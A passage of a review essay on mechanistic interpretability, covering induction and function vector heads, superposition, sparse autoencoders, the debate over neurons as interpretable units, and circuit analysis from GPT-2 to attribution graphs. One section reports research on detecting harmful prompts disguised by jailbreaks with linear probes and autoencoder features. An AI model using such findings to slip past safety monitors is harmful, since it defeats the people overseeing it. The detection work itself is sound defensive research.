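Olsson and colleagues distinguished few-shot accuracy from falling loss, and their claim has held up fairly well on the measure they used, token-loss difference. Induction heads contribute to this difference in models far larger than those in the original ablations. It is still unproven whether they account for most of it in the largest models, because Yin and Steinhardt compared two groups of heads rather than measuring each group's share, and induction heads' lead over the other group shrank as models grew.

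The claim does not hold in the broader form that many readers took from the paper, which is that induction heads are the main reason large models can learn a task from examples. Olsson and colleagues encouraged this reading by writing about in-context learning in general and by giving examples of heads that translate and match categories, which looked like few-shot learning. Yin and Steinhardt's results undermine the assumption that a mechanism behind the falling loss would also be behind few-shot accuracy. That assumption had connected these examples to the paper's main measurements.

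The test is less decisive about the looser induction heads that Olsson and colleagues proposed, which copy random tokens but also match words by meaning. Such a head could score highly on both measures, and ablation with exclusion would then leave it in place. The experiment shows that heads which copy but carry little task information are nearly dispensable for few-shot learning in large models, but it leaves open whether heads that do both are dispensable. However, few heads are at the top of both lists, and removing function vector heads outside the top 2% for induction still did severe damage.

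### Do function vector heads grow out of induction heads?

Yin and Steinhardt also tracked individual heads through the training of the seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000, and function vector heads at about step 16,000. Many heads that became function vector heads had high induction scores early on, which fell as their function vector scores rose. No head changed from a function vector head into an induction head. Few-shot accuracy began to improve when induction heads appeared, long before function vector heads were strong.

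Yin and Steinhardt suggested two explanations. Induction might be a simpler mechanism that helps a model learn the function vector mechanism and is then replaced by it. Alternatively, the heads might keep doing both, and their induction scores might fall only because they divide their attention among more jobs. The researchers preferred the first explanation because function vector heads with low induction scores were important in their own right. But that explanation does not account for the function vector heads that never had high induction scores.

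If models need induction heads as a stepping stone, suppressing copying during training should delay or prevent few-shot learning. Şahin and colleagues' model, trained with copyable tokens ignored, provides a test. Its accuracy at repeating random sequences ended up 66% lower than the normal model's. At step 5,000, its accuracy was 13.3%, compared with 93.7% for the normal model and 93.5% for a model trained with the same number of tokens ignored at random, so the number of ignored tokens did not cause the drop.

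They then gave both models 34 tasks that call for a new answer rather than one found in the input, such as translating a word. Some of these tasks have only a few possible answers, so the right one may still appear among the examples by chance. To rule this out, Şahin and colleagues ran the tasks again, leaving out any examples that shared the right answer.

| Average accuracy on 34 tasks | Normal training | Copying suppressed |
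|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| No example shares the right answer | 15.1% | 22.1% |

Few-shot learning appeared at about the same time in both models, and function vector heads still formed and mattered. A sharp phase change is evidently not necessary for few-shot learning, but induction itself might be, since the second model developed some induction heads, though they were fewer and weaker. The main comparison also used one training run of each kind, and both models did poorly on most of the tasks.

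The table also shows that few-shot accuracy partly measures copying from the examples, not just learning the task. The normal model's accuracy fell by more than five points when the answer no longer appeared among the examples. On three tasks that involve whole sentences, it fell from 39.2% to 4.7%. A study that uses tasks with only a few labels may therefore attribute few-shot learning to induction heads when they are partly just copying a common label.

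### Training models to rely more on induction

Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tried the opposite intervention. They added snippets of 20 random tokens, repeated twice in a row, to the training data. At first, a snippet preceded about half of the natural texts, and this share fell steadily to zero. They trained models of 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters with and without the snippets, using the same amount of compute for both.

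In the two smaller sizes, the models trained with snippets had slightly more induction heads, and had them in earlier layers, but their few-shot results were about the same as those of the models trained only on natural text. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained only on natural text did better on 19 tasks from Todd and colleagues' collection. The smaller models are better evidence on whether more induction helps, because at 1 billion parameters the snippets had not clearly produced more induction. The model trained without them had higher early peaks in its induction scores, and 12 of its selected heads had positive scores, compared with six in the model trained with them. The snippets also replaced some natural text, and the models trained with them were worse at predicting ordinary text at every size.

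Removing induction heads still hurt. The next table gives the relative change in average accuracy on the 19 tasks.

| Parameters | Natural text: induction heads removed | Natural text: random heads removed | With snippets: induction heads removed | With snippets: random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
| 0.5 billion | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
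| 1 billion | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

Sabry and Belz concluded that training on snippets spreads induction across redundant heads, so the model depends less on any one of them. The 17% gain from removing random heads suggests the results may be noisy, at least in the smallest model.

These ablations do not contradict Yin and Steinhardt, because Sabry and Belz chose heads by induction score alone, without sparing function vector heads. They removed the top 2% of heads in each layer, with a minimum of one. Since their models have at most 24 heads per layer, this meant removing one head from every layer, or 4–8% of all heads. Some of these could easily have been function vector heads, and the test tasks came from the same collection that researchers use to find function vector heads.

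A model's architecture can also change how much it depends on induction. The models that Kapl and colleagues trained included an ordinary 36-layer transformer, one grown from four layers to 36 by repeatedly duplicating layers in the middle, and a looped one that applied a single block of eight layers twice. When the researchers removed larger numbers of induction heads, the grown and looped models lost more than the ordinary one in few-shot performance and in the token-loss difference.

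In the grown model, this dependence traced back to the original four-layer network, which had learned induction before the first duplication. Ten of the grown model's 12 strongest induction heads descended from two heads in that network. The grown model also solved more school mathematics problems, leading by about seven percentage points when the prompt contained eight examples. But function vector heads still mattered more than induction heads for few-shot performance in all three models.

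### Induction heads as smoothed counts

While these studies narrowed the role of induction heads, others described more fully what the heads compute. Two tests from 2022 had shown that trained induction heads also use longer matches than the simple rule allows for. D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026) formalized this in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*. They studied sequences in which the probabilities for each token depend only on the previous *k* tokens. That dependence changes from one sequence to the next, so the model has to infer it from the sequence itself.

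Predicting the next token by counting what followed earlier occurrences of the last *k* tokens has two weaknesses. Long exact matches are rare, and any token that has not yet followed them gets a probability of zero. Language models before neural networks used smoothing, which gives some weight to shorter matches and adds a small constant to every count. D'Angelo and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer can do both with the induction mechanism.

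In their construction, *k* heads in the first layer copy the previous *k* tokens into each position. A single head in the second layer compares the latest *k* tokens with those before every earlier position *s*, and gives that position the weight

$$w_s = \exp\Big(\sum_{r\,\in\,\text{matches}} \beta_r\Big)$$

The sum runs over the places where the two contexts agree, and $\beta_r$ is the importance of a match *r* tokens back. The predicted probability of token *m* is then

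$$P(m) = \frac{c/|V| + \sum_{s:\,x_s=m} w_s}{c + \sum_s w_s}$$

where $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. The constant *c* comes from attention to a special token at the start of the text and has the same effect as adding a little to every count. Without such a token, *c* is zero. Elhage and colleagues had seen induction heads attend to a token of this kind when they found no match, and here it has a statistical use.

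Take the sequence A B C D B E F B E A B, with *k* = 2 and no start token. The latest two tokens are A B. They occurred once before, followed by C. In two other places, only the B matches, and E follows both times. Nothing matches at the remaining six positions. If both values of β are the same, the predictions are:

| β | Probability of C | Probability of E | All other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 29% | 32% |
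| 2 | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| 5 | 99% | 1% | less than 0.1% |

The head follows the exact match when β is large, like the textbook induction head, but uses both exact and partial matches when β is smaller.

The proof shows only that suitable weights exist, so D'Angelo and colleagues also trained transformers on these sequences. The trained models developed the predicted attention patterns, and they matched or beat classical counting methods in settings where smoothing should help. Induction heads are therefore better statistical predictors than the word "copying" suggests. They still predict from what followed similar contexts, which does not explain how a model recalls a fact such as the capital of Peru.

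### A less clear boundary

In 2025, Yang and colleagues described symbolic induction heads, which continue a pattern of abstract roles instead of particular tokens. In the rule ABA, for instance, the third item repeats the first, whatever the items are. They found that these heads largely overlap with function vector heads (a correlation of 0.82) and suggested that function vectors carry out symbolic induction.

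*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tests this idea in Gemma 2-2B, a small Google model. Without examples, the model followed the ABA rule 1% of the time and the ABB rule 11% of the time. Adding the matching function vector raised accuracy to 86% and 89%. With the vector still added, removing seven symbolic induction heads left accuracy at 89% for ABB but lowered it to 65% for ABA. The function vector could thus replace the heads' output completely for ABB and partly for ABA, as one would expect if both carry much the same information. However, the evidence comes from one model and two very simple rules.

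If the result extends to other tasks, some function vector heads would be performing induction on something other than tokens, and a score based on repeated random tokens would miss them. The looser hypothesis of 2022 would then be closer to the truth than the ablations suggest.

Function vector heads also differ in their effects. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) selects heads in three Pythia models by how strongly they react to the labels in the examples, and finds that some work against the correct answer. Yin and Steinhardt's score should rank such heads low because it gives high scores only to heads that make the right answer more likely. Two studies that choose function vector heads in different ways may therefore be removing heads with opposite effects.

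## From neurons to learned features and back

Researchers could mostly study induction heads without looking at neurons, but neurons were central to the first claim of 2020, which made features the units to study and treated a single neuron as the simplest place to find one. Looking for features in single neurons worked poorly at first in language models, and researchers suspected superposition. From 2023, much of the field stopped trying to interpret neurons and instead trained second networks to extract features. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who had led the work on curve detectors, argued that this change had been unnecessary.

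### When a network gains by mixing features

Elhage, Olah and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced superposition in networks small enough to inspect completely. Each network received a list of feature values $x$, compressed it into a shorter list $h$, and tried to rebuild the original:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^Th + b)$$

Each column of $W$ is the direction that stands for one feature. Training reduced the squared difference between $x$ and $x'$.

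With five features and two dimensions, the result depended on how often the features were present. When they were common, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When they were rare, it represented all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a blogger's account of the work, describes this as a two-neuron network simulating a five-neuron one. Features stored this way interfere with each other, and the interference grows as more of them share the space.

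Three features in two dimensions are easier to work out by hand. Place their directions 120° apart:

$$w_1 = (1,\ 0), \qquad w_2 = \left(-\tfrac12,\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad w_3 = \left(-\tfrac12,\ -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

The interference between two features is the dot product of their directions, which is cos 120° = −½ for every pair. So a feature with a value of 1 adds 1 to its own reading and −½ to each of the others. With no constant, the network then gives:

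| Features present | Readings before the ReLU | Readings after it | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| First and second | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 | ½ |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 3 |

The model recovers a feature perfectly when it appears alone, because its interference with the others is negative and the ReLU removes it. When two features appear together, the model recovers each at half strength, and when three appear together, they cancel out.

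The alternative is to give two features a dimension each and always guess the average for the third. If each feature is present with probability *p*, independently of the others, the average errors are

$$\text{shared: } \tfrac32p^2(1+p) \qquad\qquad \text{separate: } p(1-p)$$

Sharing is better whenever *p* is below one third. Its error is about 65 times smaller at *p* = 1%, but more than twice as large at *p* = 50%. Features such as "this text is in Hebrew" are absent from most text, so a language model can benefit a lot from sharing.

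The two compressed numbers are confusing when examined one at a time, because the first, $x_1 - \tfrac12x_2 - \tfrac12x_3$, responds to all three features and the second mixes two of them. Yet the network has three clean features that anyone who knew their directions could read, which was the argument for looking beyond individual neurons.

Elhage and colleagues also trained a small network to compute absolute values and found that it could do so with its features in superposition. This matters because MLP neurons compute features as well as store them. The toy models show that superposition can happen and under what conditions, but not whether it happens in the neurons of real language models.

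### Sparse autoencoders

If a layer's activations are sums of a few directions from a large set, researchers should be able to recover the set by searching for directions that rebuild every activation from as few parts as possible. A sparse autoencoder does this search. Its encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a long list of feature values $f$, and its decoder turns the list back into a vector:

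$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_ex + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_df + b_d$$

Each column of $W_d$ is one feature's direction. Training minimizes

$$\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i$$

where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second is a penalty that favours short explanations.

The example with 120° angles shows why the penalty is needed. The three directions add up to zero, so more than one set of feature values reconstructs the activation (1, 0) exactly. The first feature could be at 1 with the other two at 0, or at 1.5 with the other two at 0.5. The reconstruction error is zero either way, but the penalties are λ and 2.5λ, so minimizing the loss selects the single feature.

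The penalty also makes feature values slightly too small. For a lone feature whose true value is 1, the loss is $(1-f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is lowest at $f = 1 - \lambda/2$. With λ at 0.2, the autoencoder gives 0.9 instead of 1. Later designs changed the penalty partly to avoid this. More seriously, neither term of the loss measures whether a person can understand a feature or whether the model uses it, so researchers had to check both separately.

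Bricken, Templeton and colleagues made the first well-known check at Anthropic in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). They decomposed the 512-neuron MLP layer of a one-layer transformer into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language, web requests, Hebrew and nutrition statements. Most of these could not be seen in any single neuron. A human evaluator scored neurons and features for interpretability on a scale up to 14, without knowing which were which. The median feature scored 12, while the median neuron scored 0, meaning that the evaluator could not form a hypothesis about it.

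A year later, in "Scaling Monosemanticity" (2024), the Anthropic group applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. They trained three autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through the model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. For part of the evaluation, another language model replaced the human judge and used a four-step scale to rate how well a text sample fitted a feature's description. When the researchers increased the activation of a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. A reader commenting on *I am the Golden Gate Bridge*, a post about the episode, pointed out that the group also let people browse 1,000 randomly selected features from each autoencoder. These random samples are a much better guide to the average feature than the bridge feature is.

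### What the learned features left out

An autoencoder is useful for explaining a model only if the model still works when the rebuilt activations replace the real ones. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders at a single layer usually made a language model predict only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even less than a hundredth, of the compute. Studying circuits means inserting autoencoders at several layers, which could worsen predictions further.

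Few people outside the field realized this, Bushnaq thought, partly because of how papers reported the damage. Many gave the share of loss recovered, compared with zeroing the activations altogether. Suppose a model's loss is 2.0 nats normally, 10.0 with the activations zeroed and 2.4 with the autoencoder in place. Then the autoencoder recovers

$$\frac{10.0 - 2.4}{10.0 - 2.0} = 95\%$$

which sounds excellent. But the missing 0.4 nats is as large as the whole token-loss difference that Olsson's group had attributed to induction heads. Neel Nanda replied that the conversion to compute was hard to do reliably, and guessed that autoencoders could be useful tools anyway.

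Another problem was that the learned features changed with the training run. If an autoencoder finds a model's real units, a second one trained on the same data should find them too, but Paulo and Belrose had shown that it mostly doesn't. Some of the features that differ may be equally valid ways to divide up the same activations. But they would then be convenient descriptions, and the first claim was that features are fundamental.

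Nanda's group at Google DeepMind tested his guess on a practical task in 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts disguised by jailbreaks, tricks for getting round a model's safety training. They trained detectors on some jailbreaks and tested them on new ones. Their baseline was a linear probe, a weighted sum of a layer's activations fitted to labelled examples. According to their notes, *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, they had expected a detector built from a few autoencoder features to do better on new jailbreaks because it would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training examples.

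The results went the other way:

- Linear probes were nearly perfect, including on the new jailbreaks.
- A single autoencoder feature could not even fit the training examples.
- About 20 features together could fit them, and did well on similar test prompts, but did clearly worse than the linear probe on new jailbreaks.
- Retraining the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap.

A linear probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction also did worse than one trained on the original activations, so the autoencoder had lost information useful for the task. After this and parallel work, Smith and colleagues deprioritized basic research on sparse autoencoders.

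Another group had found similar results when comparing probes under difficult conditions, such as scarce data, unbalanced classes and wrong labels. Probes on autoencoder features did not consistently beat ordinary ones. Simple baselines could also spot bad datasets and accidental correlations, a use for which autoencoders had looked promising. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* adds that better reconstruction, which the field had used to measure its progress, may be a poor guide to practical value.

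All of these tasks start from a concept that the researcher can already name and label. An autoencoder might still be useful for finding concepts that nobody thought to look for, and detection tasks barely test that use.

#### Are features directions at all?

The success of linear probes is good evidence for the other half of the first claim, that features correspond to directions. Olah wrote in 2024 that this should mean that adding a feature's direction adds the feature, and that a longer vector means more of the same feature. Researchers can test this with steering vectors, which they add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found counterexamples to both predictions in ordinary language models. He trained a single steering vector that produced four different behaviours at four different strengths. He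 also trained two vectors that each worked for one task, but whose sum steered the model towards a third, unrelated task.

Hewitt trained these vectors to behave oddly, so they don't show that a model's own features behave this way. They do show that a direction's meaning depends on its length and on whatever else is present. This is consistent with the 2020 definition of a feature as a weighted sum of neurons, but not with the habit of treating every direction as a concept.

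### Cammarata's reversal

On 15 October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition had been the wrong explanation from the start. He now works at Goodfire, which sells interpretability products and so has a commercial interest in readable models. He calls the essay informal and its thesis a working hypothesis.

Cammarata begins with the car circuit in *Zoom In*, which he and Olah found in 2019. They thought the network was storing car information in dog neurons for later layers to pick out. He now says that no later layer reads that combination of neurons. He never saw another such circuit and knows of no other published example.

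His alternative is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts with one function and develops related ones. One language-model neuron detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the end result might call the neuron polysemantic. He similarly explains the InceptionV1 neuron that responded to both cats and cars by the V shape they share.

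Superposition predicts that a neuron's meanings should be unrelated, because unrelated features seldom appear together and so rarely interfere. It also predicts that a smaller network should have to mix more of them. Recursive generalization predicts that the meanings should be related, and that researchers should be able to watch one develop from another during training. Cammarata trained image networks across a 300-fold range of sizes and reports that the small ones had broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, instead of stranger mixtures.

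He also blames InceptionV1's design for much of the confusion. He had found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. With the kind of architectural changes that later researchers introduced to help deep networks learn, but the same size and training data, he rates 99–100% of that layer's neurons as easily interpretable. That result comes from an altered network, however. He also retrained the original design and followed the least interpretable neurons he could find, which he says were beginning to respond to related features.

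For language models, he offers a preliminary audit of Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B. Neurons in such models can be strongly positive or strongly negative, so he counts each sign, or pole, separately. By his estimate, about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, the project he had started at OpenAI to explain neurons automatically found only about 1.7% of them interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

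The weak point is deciding what counts as one job. "Cat" and "car" were the field's standard example of unrelated things until somebody proposed that a V shape links them, and a determined reader can find a link between most pairs of concepts. Cammarata admits that the percentages depend on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as "one thing". He thinks the exact figure matters less than why things share a neuron. That is fair, but the claim that the reasons are rarely arbitrary needs to be tested by judges who don't know which answer to expect, like those Bricken's group used.

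#### The replies

The essay spread quickly. According to a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting in *Media Monitor* (2026), one researcher called it a major moment in scientific history. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought it was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems easier. Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it changed the big picture significantly. International Business Times UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) put his objection more sharply, as a complaint that the essay stretched the word "readable" too far.

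The harshest reply came from Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research nonprofit. He wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture. His standard is much stricter than Cammarata's. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of tiny networks trained on simple algorithmic tasks. The largest one ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters, and a serious attempt to understand one with 432 failed. Researchers can know what makes each neuron fire without knowing how the network gets its answers, so Hilton could be right even if Cammarata's 90% is accurate.

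Cammarata told the magazine that some people had taken his claims too far, and that it was still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

### Three tests on one language model

The technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 10 November. Cammarata is the last of its five authors. The paper studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model whose MLP layers consist of many groups of neurons, called experts. A router picks a few experts for each token, and one more, the shared expert, is always on.

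Each neuron multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs, $g$ and $u$, after passing the first through a smoothed version of the ReLU:

$$a = \frac{g}{1+e^{-g}}\;u$$

If $g$ is 3, the activation is about 5.7 when $u$ is 2 and about −5.7 when $u$ is −2. If $g$ is −3, the activation is close to zero for either value of $u$. The gate $g$ therefore mostly determines whether the neuron fires, and the sign of $u$ determines whether it fires positively or negatively.

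Tigges and colleagues first tested for sparsity. For each token, they kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. The loss rose by only 2.9%. If a model's normal loss were 2 nats, this increase would typically lower the probability it gives the correct token by about 6%. Neurons had most of their effect when their activations were above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

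Next, they asked how many functions a neuron has. They traced which earlier neurons drove it and which later ones used its output, and grouped these circuits into "modes". Most neurons had only one mode, or one that far outweighed the rest. A neuron for Colorado, for example, had a rare second mode for tornadoes. This definition makes neurons look less polysemantic than the older one did, because it puts more weight on how the network uses a neuron than on which texts activate it. The researchers still concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

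Finally, AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote a short description of each. A separate model that saw only the description had to do three things:

- It predicted whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- It simulated the neuron's activation on each token. Putting the simulated values in place of the neuron repaired 73% of the damage that removing it had caused, measured against the most that any repair could achieve.
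- It wrote new passages that excited the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The last of these is the most impressive, since a vague description would be unlikely to produce a record activation. The 95% is easier to achieve than it sounds, because random text seldom mentions Colorado. A passage about Utah would be a harder test. The 73% covers only strong activations, which Zimmermann's experiments had shown to be a poor guide to weaker ones. Tigges and colleagues argue that this matters less than it might, because the model barely uses the weak activations.

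A good score also has to be compared with scores for random directions, which looked as meaningful as single units when Bolukbasi's group studied BERT. The Goodfire study includes random-direction baselines but compares none of its headline figures with them.

### Checks from outside the company

The sparsity result depended on one model and on leaving the shared expert intact. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test on 23 open models. When the shared expert is counted, Goodfire's rule keeps about 18% of the neurons active for a token, rather than 7.8%. If all of these neurons are ranked together, the model needs 12% of them to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%.

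Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, a family of models from Google, it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the models grew faster than the share shrank, so the number of neurons behind each prediction rose:

| Model family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
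| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

At one description per second, reading about the largest Gemma model's neurons for a single token would take more than three days. The comparison slightly disadvantages large models, because their loss is lower to begin with and 2.9% of it allows less absolute damage. Still, it shows that a "sparse" set of neurons can be a small percentage of the total and contain a large number of neurons.

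inneratom-ai also found that neurons in two mixture-of-experts models looked selective partly because the router had already sorted the tokens. Grouping the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. The model that Goodfire studied has not had this check, and its router depends much less on which token it receives.

Support for neurons as units of analysis came from Anthropic, where much of the work on autoencoders had begun. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what a neuron adds to the residual stream instead of what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct pushes the model towards the answer "John" both for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about the author of a Gospel. Judged only by what makes it fire, this neuron would look polysemantic.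 Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that changing what a model recalls usually takes many neurons, but that most of these represent concepts related to the fact being recalled.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* then tested neurons on practical tasks. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This is close to what researchers concluded about sparse autoencoders in 2025. But neurons need no additional training, and they steered models about as well as trained methods did.

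Most of this is compatible with superposition. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. Compression is far more necessary in the stream because so many neurons share its dimensions. Linsefors argues that superposition in the neurons as well would create too much noise through interference, and that the burden of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the gain. The argument is theoretical, and she presents it as her current belief. It would explain why neurons can be readable while the individual numbers in the stream are not.

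Transcoders are related to sparse autoencoders, but they imitate what an MLP layer computes instead of reconstructing its activations. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) shows that many transcoder features read from and write to nearly the same directions as a single neuron, and fire when it fires. The remaining features vary from one training run to the next, which may explain some of the instability that had worried researchers. But they also represent many interpretable concepts that no single neuron does.

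Transcoders matter most for attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another on a single prompt. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, showed that this tracing also works on raw neurons. According to *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026), the resulting circuits for subject–verb agreement (choosing between "is" and "are") are about as sparse and faithful as those built from autoencoder features.

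## Circuit analysis at scale, and the laboratories' change of aim

The second claim made in 2020 was that weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can rigorously study and understand. Attribution graphs are a recent way to draw these circuits. Earlier work on language models stayed closer to the original plan. Researchers picked one behaviour, looked for every component behind it, and checked whether those components were enough to produce it.

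### Choosing a name in GPT-2

The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should end with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Kevin Wang, Alexandre Variengien and colleagues explained how GPT-2 Small, which has 144 attention heads, gets this right. Working backwards from the prediction, they looked first for the heads that affected it most, then for the heads that influenced those. To test a head, they replaced its output with its output for a similar sentence with other names, let the change reach only certain later components, and recorded the effect.

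The circuit works in three steps:

1. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has appeared before. A few attend directly to the first "John". Others are induction heads, which attend to the word after the first "John" with the help of previous-token heads.
2. At the end of the sentence, "inhibition" heads pick up this signal and pass it to the queries of later heads, which turns their attention away from "John".
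3. "Name mover" heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

The induction heads here only signal that a name has been repeated. This role is unusual, because the right answer is not the word that followed "John" the first time. A head can pass every test for induction and still serve another purpose in a particular circuit.

Wang's group scored the model by how far the logit for "Mary" exceeded the logit for "John". The average was 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. They set three conditions for a good explanation:

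- Faithfulness: the circuit should do the task without the other heads. When they replaced the output of every other head with an average, the circuit kept 87% of the score, or odds of about 22 to 1.
- Minimality: every head in the circuit should matter, at least when certain others are missing.
- Completeness: if researchers remove the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, the two should end up with similar scores.

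Completeness is the hardest condition to meet. When the group removed the three main name movers, the model lost only about 5% of its score, because "backup" heads that had contributed little took over. A circuit without these backups might look faithful, but removing the name movers would hurt its performance far more than the full model's. The group therefore included eight backup heads, along with two "negative" heads that lower the right name's logit, bringing the total to 26 heads.

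Even this circuit was incomplete. Removing heads at random affected the circuit and the full model similarly, but when the researchers searched for the worst combinations, they found sets whose removal affected the two very differently. They couldn't say what those sets had in common. They had also left the MLP layers running, so the 26 heads are not the entire computation. Still, the researchers used their account of the circuit to predict a failure correctly. If the circuit avoids whichever name is repeated, mentioning Mary again should lead the model to the wrong name. With an extra sentence about Mary, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one about 23% of the time, up from less than 1%.

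The 87% is also less reliable than it looks. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) showed that such scores depend heavily on details of the ablation, such as whether researchers remove whole heads or single connections.

### Automating the search

Arthur Conmy, a member of Wang's group, then worked on automating the search for components. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes an algorithm called ACDC, which treats a model as a network of connected heads and MLP layers. Starting at the output, ACDC tests each connection in turn by replacing its value with the one from an altered prompt. If the model's predictions change by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC deletes the connection.

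One test of ACDC used prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the next two digits should be above 32. ACDC kept 68 of the about 32,000 connections in GPT-2 Small. Other researchers had already found all 68 by hand, and these connections covered all five types of component in the earlier circuit. The result is impressive for a search, but it measures agreement with earlier explanations, which may themselves be incomplete.

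Backup heads are a problem for ACDC too. If either of two heads can do a job alone, removing the first doesn't change performance, so ACDC deletes its connection. Removing the second then makes the model fail at the task, so ACDC keeps that connection. The finished circuit therefore contains only the head that was tested second. Conmy and colleagues reported that ACDC tended to miss components such as the negative heads, and that its results were sensitive to the threshold and the measure of performance. ACDC also outputs only a list of connections, so researchers still have to work out what each component does.

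### Seventy billion parameters

Tom Lieberum, who had replicated induction heads as a master's student, led the first serious attempt at circuit analysis on a very large model. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum and colleagues, 2023) studied Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters and 5,120 attention heads. It examined one small part of answering multiple-choice questions, which is giving the letter of the right answer once the model has identified that answer.

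Lieberum and colleagues measured each component's direct effect on the logits of the answer letters, and found a small set of heads and MLP layers that mattered. "Correct letter" heads attended from the end of the prompt to the letter of the right answer and raised its logit. They suspected that these heads tracked an answer's position in the list, such as third. They compressed the heads' queries and keys to a few dimensions that seemed to represent this position, and the heads still worked on ordinary questions. But when random letters replaced A, B, C and D, the explanation covered only part of what the heads did.

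The existing methods could therefore be run on a model hundreds of times the size of GPT-2 Small, but it was hard to say what the components represented. The Chinchilla study also covered only the last steps of the task and did not explain how Chinchilla knew which answer was right. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) cite the study as evidence against the whole programme, because months of intensive work had produced a partial explanation that could fail when the format changed slightly.

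### How an attribution graph works

In March 2025, Anthropic published a method for analyzing models in units much smaller than heads and layers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model.

The researchers first train a substitute for the model's MLP layers, called a cross-layer transcoder. Only a small number of its features are active at a time. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones:

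$$f^{(k)} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_e^{(k)}x^{(k)}\big), \qquad \hat{y}^{(l)} = \sum_{k \le l} W_d^{(k \to l)} f^{(k)}$$

$x^{(k)}$ is the residual stream at layer $k$, $f^{(k)}$ holds the feature values for that layer, and $\hat{y}^{(l)}$ is the estimate of the MLP output at layer $l$. JumpReLU is a ReLU that also sets small positive values to zero. Letting features write to several layers makes the graphs smaller, because a feature that persists through ten layers appears once instead of ten times. The transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features.

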